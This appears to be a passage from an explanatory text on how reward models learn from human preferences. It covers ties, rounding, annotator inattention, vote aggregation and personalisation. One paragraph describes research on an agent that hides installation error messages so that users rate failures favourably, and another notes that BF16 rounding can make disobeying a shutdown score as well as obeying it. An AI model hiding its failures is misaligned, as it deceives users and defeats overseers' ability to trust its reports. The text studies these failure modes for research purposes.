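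Annotators may choose "tie" for any of these reasons, or because they missed a difference. Developers can drop the tied pairs, make annotators choose anyway, or use a formula that allows for ties. Liu and colleagues adopt one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B))).

The chance of B ≻ A has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When θ = 3, people call two equally good answers a tie half the time.

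Suppose θ is 3 and A's true score is 1 higher than B's. People then pick A 48 per cent of the time and B 11 per cent, and otherwise report a tie. With plenty of data, the difference that a reward model learns depends on what the developer does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Learned difference |
|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper formula | 1.00 |
| Annotators must choose and do so at random | 0.77 |
| Developer drops the tied pairs | 1.47 |

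All three methods put A above B, so the choice of method affects how far apart the scores are more than it affects the ranking. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when annotators must choose and settle ties at random, the Bradley–Terry model underestimates every difference in score but preserves the order. They also had language models add tie labels to an existing dataset, and fine-tuning with the Rao–Kupper formula gave better language models than fine-tuning without it. They could not repeat the test with human-labelled ties because few such datasets existed.

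The formula treats every tie label as evidence that two scores are close. This is reasonable when a stakeholder is indifferent or the difference is too small to notice, but wrong when the answers are incomparable. If the stakeholder above labelled the misspelt warm reply and the misspelt blunt one a tie, the reward model would learn similar scores for them. It would then probably rank the corrected warm reply above the misspelt blunt one, a preference she doesn't have.

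Some reward models are better than others at handling equally good answers. The test by Malik and colleagues includes questions like naming a colour of the rainbow. Their own reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.3 out of 100 on it, while the version with 8 billion scored 76.4. They designed the test with reinforcement learning in mind. If a reward model's scores for "red" and "green" differ by more than its scores for a right answer and a wrong one, training may do more to make the language model always say "red" than to stop it giving wrong answers.

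### Exact ties from rounding

Rounding can create exact ties between scores. Developers often run language models in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Between 4 and 8, BF16 values are spaced 1/32 apart, so scores of 5.00 and 5.01 both become 5. FP16, another 16-bit format, covers a narrower range of numbers in finer steps and keeps these two scores distinct. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, rounding outputs to BF16 left 132 people's records tied at the decision threshold for one language model and 177 for another. Rounding to FP16 left 10 and 26, respectively.

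Such ties can change which system looks better. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested models that rank search results by relevance. In BF16, one small Qwen model produced so many ties that a standard measure of how high the first relevant document ranked could vary by 38 percentage points, depending on the order of tied documents. The test software kept them in dataset order, where relevant documents tended to come first. With this ordering, the Qwen model beat a rival by 75.0 to 74.5 on another measure, but it lost by 68.4 to 74.2 when scores were averaged over all possible orders of the tied documents.

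Yang and colleagues reduced the range from 38 points to 1.2 by using the more precise 32-bit format FP32 for only the last step, which turns the network's output into a relevance score. A reward model usually has no such step because the network's output is already the score. Converting a rounded score to FP32 would not break its ties, so a developer would have to switch to FP32 before the network's final layer computes the score.

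The representation theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, so rounding can break its guarantee. With the shutdown score above, disobeying with a task value of 7 scores 0.9991, and obeying with a task value of −7 scores 1.0009. BF16 rounds both to exactly 1, so the agent would rank the disobedient outcome equal to the obedient one.

### Do preferences have to be complete?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption in standard reward modelling that incomparable answers don't exist, or at least don't matter. They argue that people hold several values with no common scale, and they give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally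 good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's preferences must be complete, because other people could exploit any gaps. Suppose the stakeholder above has the correct warm reply. She has no preference between it and the blunt reply, so she agrees to swap. She then swaps the blunt reply for the misspelt warm one, since she can't compare those either, and ends up worse off than when she started. Johan Gustafsson gives the fullest version of this argument, which philosophers call a money pump. Elliott Thornley replied that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find his argument convincing. His rule requires her to remember earlier offers, so a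 reward model whose only input is the prompt and the reply could not apply it for her.

A more practical objection is that a chatbot has to return something, and even silence is an outcome. That is true, and scoring every answer need not contradict any of the stakeholder's preferences. If her preferences form a partial order over finitely many answers, some complete ranking agrees with all of them. She prefers the correct warm reply to the misspelt one, and the blunt reply is incomparable to both, so three strict rankings fit her preferences, with the blunt reply first, second or last. A developer can attribute to her only what all three share, which is that the correct warm reply beats the misspelt one. The blunt reply's position comes from the training method or the developer.

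An arbitrary position does little harm in a single conversation, but it matters more when one system applies it to everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this danger, which could include steering undecided people towards the same careers. They accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within a particular task, and that a single utility function can work there. A reward model for summaries is therefore easier to defend than one that ranks answers about whether to emigrate.

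Making annotators choose doesn't remove the gaps either. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person who must choose between incomparable options weighs her values against each other, but that the weights vary from one occasion to the next. Say she rates the misspelt warm reply 8 for comfort and 2 for motivation, and the blunt reply 3 and 7. If comfort gets half the weight on average, she picks each reply half the time, as she would if she were indifferent. Correcting the spelling raises both of the warm reply's ratings by 0.2. If the weight on comfort has a standard deviation of 0.1, the corrected reply beats the blunt one only 58 per cent of the time, although it beats its own misspelt version every time. Bradley–Terry scores can't fit all three rates, because the even split implies equal scores for the misspelt and blunt replies, and the corrected reply would then have to beat the blunt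 one almost every time.

Her choices look like mistakes, even though she is applying her values sensibly. In a model by Benavoli and colleagues, an AI assistant that has only a single best estimate of her utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never gains by leaving the decision to someone who seems to make mistakes.

Their remedy is to let annotators say that they can't compare two options, and to learn several utility functions from the answers. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover both, up to an order-preserving transformation. One option then ranks above another only if it scores higher on both. This avoids forcing a ranking on options that annotators can't compare, but it can leave a developer with few ranked pairs. If the utilities are unrelated, about half of all pairs can be ranked with two utilities, and only one pair in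 16 with five.

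## Comparisons made with limited attention: votes in Chatbot Arena

Even a stakeholder who can compare every pair of answers may choose badly if she has only a minute to read them. A parent comparing two replies about university courses may pick the more polished one and miss that it gives last year's application deadline. Her choice shows her expressed preference, but a ranking of outcomes for her should represent her considered preference, which is the one she would have after taking in all the relevant facts. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models how the two preferences differ when annotators have limited attention.

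### Close answers and hidden differences

The model draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which information is costly and people gather only as much as seems worth the effort. It describes the choice between answers A and B as

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The values are those the annotator would assign after full deliberation. Attention is a non-negative number that can vary between pairs. The default covers anything that influences the choice regardless of value, such as the order or format of the answers. The equation becomes the Bradley–Terry formula when there is no default and attention is 1 on every pair. Xing derives a similar equation for a special case but treats the general one as a simplified description of annotators' behaviour.

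Suppose 52.5 per cent of annotators choose A over B, which gives log-odds of 0.1. A may be worth 0.1 more than B to annotators whose attention is 1, or 2 more to annotators whose attention is 0.05. Two summaries that differ in a few words are hard to compare because they are nearly equal in value. A fluent medical answer with a wrong dose in its fourth paragraph is much worse than a plain answer with the right dose, but an annotator may find them just as hard to compare because the difference is hidden. If annotators split evenly on both pairs, a reward model trained on their votes gives the two texts in each pair nearly equal scores. Xing considers this especially dangerous for safety, where the faults that matter are often the hardest to notice.

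### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most annotators choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. Annotators notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other two differences, perhaps because B and C have the same layout and C's mistake stands out.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
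|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

No scores reproduce these log-odds, because the leads of A over B and of B over C add up to 0.6, while A's lead over C is 0.1. When log-odds are small and annotators see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are close to the ones that minimise the sum of squared errors. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. The sum is

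(a − b − 0.1)² + (a − 0.1)² + (b − 0.5)².

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero, which gives two equations:

2a − b = 0.2
2b − a = 0.4

Doubling the upper equation and adding the lower one gives 3a = 0.8, so a is 0.267 and b is 0.333. This ranks B above A, although A is better and a majority prefers it.

The reversal happens because each score depends on all of an answer's comparisons. A's log-odds against its two rivals add up to 0.2, while B's add up to 0.4 because B's clear win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The reversal can also happen with larger majorities. If 60 per cent choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C and 88 per cent choose B over C, the exact Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. If attention were the same for every pair, it would only scale the differences between scores, and the order would be right.

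A default can distort the ranking without worsening the fit. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B, attention is 1, and B's confident tone adds 1.5 to its log-odds against any plainly written answer, including A. The log-odds of A over B are then −0.5, so only 38 per cent choose A. If every answer has a fixed bonus like this, scores can reproduce all the choices perfectly while ranking answers partly by tone.

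### Why more labels don't settle it

Xing proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate value, attention and default. Whatever values and attention someone assumes, there is a default that makes them fit the data. The 52.5 per cent majority for A has at least these three explanations:

| Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
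| −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In the last row, B is the better answer. More labels would only measure the 0.1 more precisely, and a larger reward model would still be fitted to the same log-odds. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets a parameter much like attention vary with the context and the answer. Such a model can help if it uses independent knowledge of where annotators go wrong, which the choices alone cannot supply.

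The ambiguity is less severe without defaults. If attention is above zero, the majority then always favours the better answer, so choice frequencies determine the order of each pair but not the size of the difference. In Xing's example, a developer could read the correct order, A, B, C, directly from the majorities. Standard preference data rarely allow this because they usually contain one choice per pair. Inattention also cannot make majorities form a cycle unless there are defaults or people disagree about value.

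Even when a developer knows how attentive annotators are, low attention makes labels much less informative. Suppose one answer is worth 1 more than the other, there is no default, and the developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of picking the wrong one. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels if attention is 1 and 325 if attention is 0.1, and no number of labels is enough if attention is zero.

### Votes between language models

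To look for these effects in real choices, Xing used a public dataset of 57,477 votes between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 per cent of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing split the log-odds for these pairs into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. In the example with A, B and C, it makes up 31 per cent.

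Chance alone produces some cyclic component, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic component averaged 2.5 per cent in these simulations and exceeded 3.5 per cent in one in twenty. One as large as that observed would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes.

But it comes close, since the best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. For comparison, a fair coin toss carries one bit. No individual cycle stood out either. The result also depends partly on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the probability of such a result by chance rose to 6 per cent, and it rose further when the analysis included pairs with fewer votes.

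Xing acknowledges that the cyclic part need not come from inattention, because the votes pool many people and prompts. Suppose half the voters care only about a quality on which A leads B and C by 3, and the other half care only about another on which A and B both lead C by 3. Every voter is fully attentive and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Overall, 73 per cent choose A over B and 73 per cent choose B over C. A single set of scores that fits those two results would predict that 88 per cent choose A over C, but 95 per cent do.

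The test can also miss the biases that matter most for a ranking. If voters like long answers and some models always write them, those models gain a fixed advantage. Scores can represent that advantage perfectly, so none of it would appear in the cyclic part.

### Response times and gaze

Arena votes don't record how carefully anyone read. To examine attention more directly, Xing used an experiment that Tavares and colleagues published in 2017. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the correct answer and the size of the difference for every choice. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

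The same difference affected some participants far more than others. Each one-step increase in the difference between the bars added 0.45 to one participant's log-odds of choosing correctly and 2.70 to another's. At a difference of one step, the first would be right 61 per cent of the time and the second 94 per cent. Eyesight or effort may explain this as much as attention does, since Xing's model combines all three in one number.

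Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the increase for a one-step difference in angle. However, people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

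Judging angles is also very different from judging chatbot answers. The participants had everything they needed on the screen, but an annotator may need to check a source or wait weeks to learn whether advice was good.

### When annotators cannot see the effects

People can misjudge an answer they have read carefully if they can't see the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. A user who sees no error believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked, so she values a log without errors at 8, even if the agent hid the failure. A reward model trained on her choices therefore ranks a hidden failure above a visible one.

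Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows what users believe when they see each log can sometimes infer the true values, but in other cases several sets of values still fit. Users' beliefs about the AI system also affect their choices. In a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's preferences changed when researchers changed what participants believed about an agent's abilities.

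An experiment with a shopping chatbot shows how much hidden consequences can matter. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had them ask a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. One version of the chatbot had learned from judgments made right after each conversation, and the other from judgments made after the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

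| Chatbot's training | Rating before | Rating after | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgments after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Right after their conversations, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. Once they knew the outcome, they clearly preferred the better one. The participants were acting on requirements the researchers had assigned, and a language model made the training judgments, so the size of the gap may be different for real customers. Still, the experiment shows that the ratings people give at the end of a conversation can contain very little information about which chatbot serves them better.

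### Length, citations and confidence

Some features of an answer are easy to see but only loosely connected to its quality. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes between chatbots that search the web and used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly features of the answers were associated with winning. Voters favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). In a subset of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded citations almost equally whether or not they supported the text.

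These are correlations, and preferring longer answers is not necessarily a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user wants. The coefficient for length was less than half as large for simple factual questions. A preference for irrelevant citations is harder to defend, since few people would prefer them on reflection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists confidence among the common sources of error, meaning that annotators prefer a fluent but wrong answer.

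### Ratings without a preference behind them

Xing assumes that every annotator would reach a definite judgment after enough thought. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion or formed one on the spot.

Researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, an annotator gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0. On reflection, that annotator would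 probably judge both requests harmful, but there may be no score that the first annotator would settle on for the greeting.

Inconsistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding them reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

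### Assistance, experts and response times

Xing recommends methods that increase judges' attention to the comparisons that matter, because collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't increase it. Showing the judge a simulated outcome, as Liang and colleagues did, is one form of assisted evaluation, but it works only as well as the simulation. The outcomes in their experiment were easy to simulate because a product either had the required feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues expect advice with complicated long-term effects to need more elaborate methods.

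AI assistance can also reduce annotators' effort. If they copy the assistant's verdicts, the reward model learns the assistant's ranking instead of the stakeholder's. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) addresses the concern that people who label data with an AI system's help may rely on it instead of checking its work. It proposes mixing in test items with known answers and paying annotators a bonus for getting them right.

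Experts may notice faults that other annotators miss. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. The researchers also preferred answers whose citations supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons by 102 researchers. After they adjusted for how much unique content each answer had, length no longer had a significant effect, and extra citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning. The platforms differ in their questions as well as their voters, so expertise may explain only part of the contrast.

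An expert's considered preference may still differ from the stakeholder's. When three experts judged 100 Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user's vote 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the user knows what the question was for. A doctor can spot a wrong dose in a medical answer, but a patient may be a better judge of whether the explanation is clear.

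Response times are cheaper than either remedy, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes them as essentially free to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard psychological model of how people decide. A running total starts at zero and drifts at a speed equal to the difference in score, with random noise added, until it reaches +½ and the person picks A, or −½ and she picks B. On average, the final total equals the speed multiplied by the time taken, so

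difference in score = average final total / average time.

If 73 per cent of choices go to A, the average final total is 0.73 × ½ − 0.27 × ½, or 0.23. If the average time is also 0.23, in the model's units, the difference is 1.

Xing hopes that response times will help to distinguish close answers from those with a hidden difference. Response times could expose annotators who decide too quickly, but the running total responds only to differences that the annotator notices. If no annotator spots the wrong dose in the medical answer, the total barely drifts towards the better answer, and the choices and response times look the same as they would for two equally good answers.

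## One reward model for many people, or one for each

Even fully attentive annotators may want different things. A single reward model trained on all their labels can rank outcomes in an order that none of them shares.

### How pooled choices become a ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. When a developer pools choices without recording who made them, the annotator's identity is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

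The theorem assumes that the developer knows the exact share of people who prefer one answer to the other in every pair, that the reward model can give any answer any score, and that finite best-fitting scores exist. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For a fixed prompt, let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, so p(y, y) = 1/2.

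1. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. This means that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the sampled answers z equals the average of p(y, z), which is y's Borda score. In other words, the model predicts each answer's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.
2. Define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the same answers z. Every answer's Borda score is then f(r(y)), with the same f for all of them.
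3. Because σ is strictly increasing, so is f. One answer therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward score.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A ≻ B ≻ C and 40 per cent rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. Take the other two answers as equally likely rivals:

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 |
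| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 |

The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks them B, A, C, an ordering nobody holds. The model also predicts that only 42 per cent prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact shares.

B may still be a good choice for the group, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers over those that win particular contests, and they note the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. A developer could defend B as a compromise, but not by claiming that users prefer the order B, A, C.

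### Which rivals the developer samples

A Borda score depends on the alternatives, so changing the mix of sampled answers can change the ranking. In the example, B leads because it beats C every time. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, the model ranks A first.

Near-copies can have the same effect. Suppose the language model supplying the answers writes A in four slightly different wordings, and B and C once each. If people are indifferent between the wordings, each version of A has a Borda score of (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.54, and B has a score of (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52. Adding three paraphrases has moved A above B, although no one's preferences have changed. This matters for reward models because language models often produce many versions of one answer.

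Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Near-copies then share the weight of one region. If the regions around A, B and C are equally large, B returns to first place. The developer still has to choose the embedding and the measure of distance, and these choices determine which answers count as copies.

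### What win rates leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling people's preferences with an example much like the university adviser discussed earlier. A company asks its chatbot's customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who depend on the information.

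Suppose leaving out the grant makes 80 per cent of users better off by 1 unit each and the other 20 per cent worse off by 10 units each. The average effect is a loss of 1.2 units, yet 80 per cent of choices favour the answer without the grant, and the reward model scores it higher. Pairwise choices don't provide a common unit for comparing gains and losses across users, but anyone who accepts these numbers would conclude that the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

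People who understand the rule can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, the 60 per cent who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. If they all did so, B's Borda score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would come first with 0.6. A would still come first if only slightly more than a third of them lied. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but customers and interest groups who care about the chatbot's answers might.

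Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and their method detected the conflict without information about which standard each annotator had applied. A developer can tell from a wide distribution that an answer is contentious, but not which people are on which side, so the distribution can't be used to rank answers for any of them.

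One choice from each person is not enough to distinguish disagreement from indifference. If a population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly favour each answer. Asking the same people again would help. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of voter in a population and the proportion of each.

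### Taking a majority vote before training

Some developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority label. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fitted scores then follow a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by the number of other answers it beats in a majority vote.

In the example, A beats B and C, and B beats C. The model therefore ranks A first, B second and C third, as the larger group does. Because A never loses, the best-fitting scores are again finite only with a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.

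Xiao and colleagues prove that the Copeland version ranks an answer first whenever it wins a majority against each of the others. Standard training doesn't guarantee this, as the example shows. But the Copeland version counts a majority of 51 per cent as much as unanimity. In that example, the 40 per cent who rank A last have no influence on the result.

Xiao and colleagues also use their theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Labels are expensive, so developers often buy only one for each pair. Each pair then has a unanimous "majority" of one, and the fit recovers any consistent ranking in the data. But that ranking may not be the population's. Suppose a different randomly drawn person labels each pair in the example. Everyone prefers B to C, so only the other two labels can vary:

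| Labels | Chance | Fitted ordering |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C | 36% | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| B over A, A over C | 24% | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| A over B, C over A | 24% | A ~ B ~ C |
| B over A, C over A | 16% | B ≻ C ≻ A |

The majority's ordering is the most likely result, but it appears only about a third of the time. With many prompts, a neural network also learns from similar answers elsewhere in the data, so it effectively has several labels for each kind of choice. This will average out some of the chance variation and probably move the network's ranking back towards Borda scores.

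### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

The Borda ranking does respect unanimity. If everyone prefers B to C and has a consistent ranking, B does at least as well as C against every rival, so B's score is higher. This guarantee can fail when a reward model has to compute scores from features, as every practical one does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It proves that Bradley–Terry training can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers, which violates the Pareto axiom. The proof covers a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

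*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with one voter and three answers. In a numerical version of the paper's example, the voter values an answer at 0.5 times its first feature plus 1 times its second. The reward model can use any two weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Answer | Features | Voter's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
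| D | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| E | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| F | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter ranks F above E, but the fitted model ranks E above F. Weights in the voter's proportions would order all three answers correctly, with a total loss of 1.68. The best-fitting weights, roughly 1.00 and 0.06, lower the loss to 1.34. D is far from the other two answers in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there makes the predicted probability of both of D's wins much higher. E and F are so similar that getting their order wrong adds little to the loss.

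The example needs a limit on the weights, because larger weights would otherwise keep lowering the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement between annotators also keeps the weights small. When people disagree about a pair, a large score difference in either direction produces a high loss. Ge and colleagues' original proof uses this effect with two groups of voters and six answers.

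Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded weights. The theorems show that such cases exist but don't show that they are common. The reward models in use are also far larger than these models, and their developers usually train the features along with the final weights.

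### Repairs and what they achieve

Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote must sometimes violate unanimity. They propose a method that fills the ranking one place at a time. It tries answers in Copeland order and accepts one only if some linear reward model can rank it there while matching every unanimous preference. The method works if each voter's own ranking fits a linear model, which a developer can't easily check.

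Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They show that ordinary training produces a linear model that respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared answers point equally often in all directions and have equal lengths. Equal lengths would remove the advantage that D's large differences had in the example above. The result holds under idealised conditions, and the model can still contradict majorities.

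*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides the most practical test so far. Its method lets each answer's score differ from the linear formula by its own correction, then finds the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them. A new answer has no correction, so only the linear part can score it after training. One version of the method therefore also adds a penalty for pairs that the linear part ranks wrongly.

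Nasipuri and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people who are discussing a political question. Five participants had ranked four statements on each question. The researchers sampled 500 questions and compared the linear part of their model with a linear Bradley–Terry model:

| Pairs that the model reverses | Linear Bradley–Terry | Repaired model |
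|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Reversals of unanimous preferences are therefore uncommon in these data, but they do occur outside specially constructed examples. The repair improves results more for majority preferences. Not every reversal of a majority preference is a fault, because an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model also contradicts some majorities, as it did with A and B. The researchers counted reversals among the pairs they had used to fit the models, so the figures don't show how well the repaired model would rank new statements. Five people also all agree far more often than a thousand would, so unanimity is a weaker safeguard for a large population.

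### Building a reward model for one person

All these methods still give one ordering for everyone. A developer who wants an ordering for each person can record who made each choice and train a separate model for each person, but each model then has very little data. *PRISM*, the dataset of scored chatbot answers in which some annotators contradicted themselves, contains about 19.5 comparisons per participant, according to *EXACT* (2026). As a baseline for its own method, *EXACT* trained a separate set of adjustments to a reward model for each of ten participants. It did this with three underlying language models, and the results predicted 55, 59 and 50 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

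Most methods therefore share what they learn between people. *LoRe* (2025) trains a small number of reward functions on everyone's choices and gives person i her own weights for combining them:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖRₖ(x, y).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For a new person, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes a few comparisons.

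Suppose there are two shared functions. R₁ gives A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, and R₂ gives them 0, 2 and 1. For someone who puts weight w on R₁, the three answers score 2w, 2 − w and 1 − w. This gives three possible orderings:

| Weight on R₁ | Ordering |
|---|---|
| More than 2/3 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| Less than 1/3 | B ≻ C ≻ A |

If a person's choices contain no errors, her choice of A over B shows that w is above 2/3, which is enough to infer her whole ordering from the model even though she has never seen C. This inference relies on the shared functions being right for her. No weights put C above B, so the model can't reproduce the ordering of a person who prefers C to B, however many comparisons she makes.

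The same problem can arise for new users. Suppose w = 1 for the larger group in the earlier example and w = 0 for the smaller group. A developer who gives new users the average weight, 0.6, assigns them the ordering B, A, C, which again nobody holds.

Other methods share different parts of the model. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) divides the changes to the network's parameters into one matrix for everybody and a smaller one for each person. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a hidden variable that describes the user and makes the scores depend on it, and it needs no fixed user identifiers. *P-GenRM* (2026) presents a language model that writes an evaluation for the user before giving a score, which takes longer than producing a number directly.

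### Data about individuals

These methods need datasets that link many choices to each person. The original PRISM study recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries, who described their backgrounds and values and rated up to four answers to each opening prompt. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset with persistent user identities, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several answers per prompt. The newer Community Alignment dataset is much larger, with 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries.

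Differences in ratings don't always reflect different preferences. *PEARL* reports that PRISM participants' average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. But someone who rates every answer 11 points higher than her neighbour does still ranks them in the same order. A developer has to compare how two people rank answers to the same prompt before concluding that they disagree.

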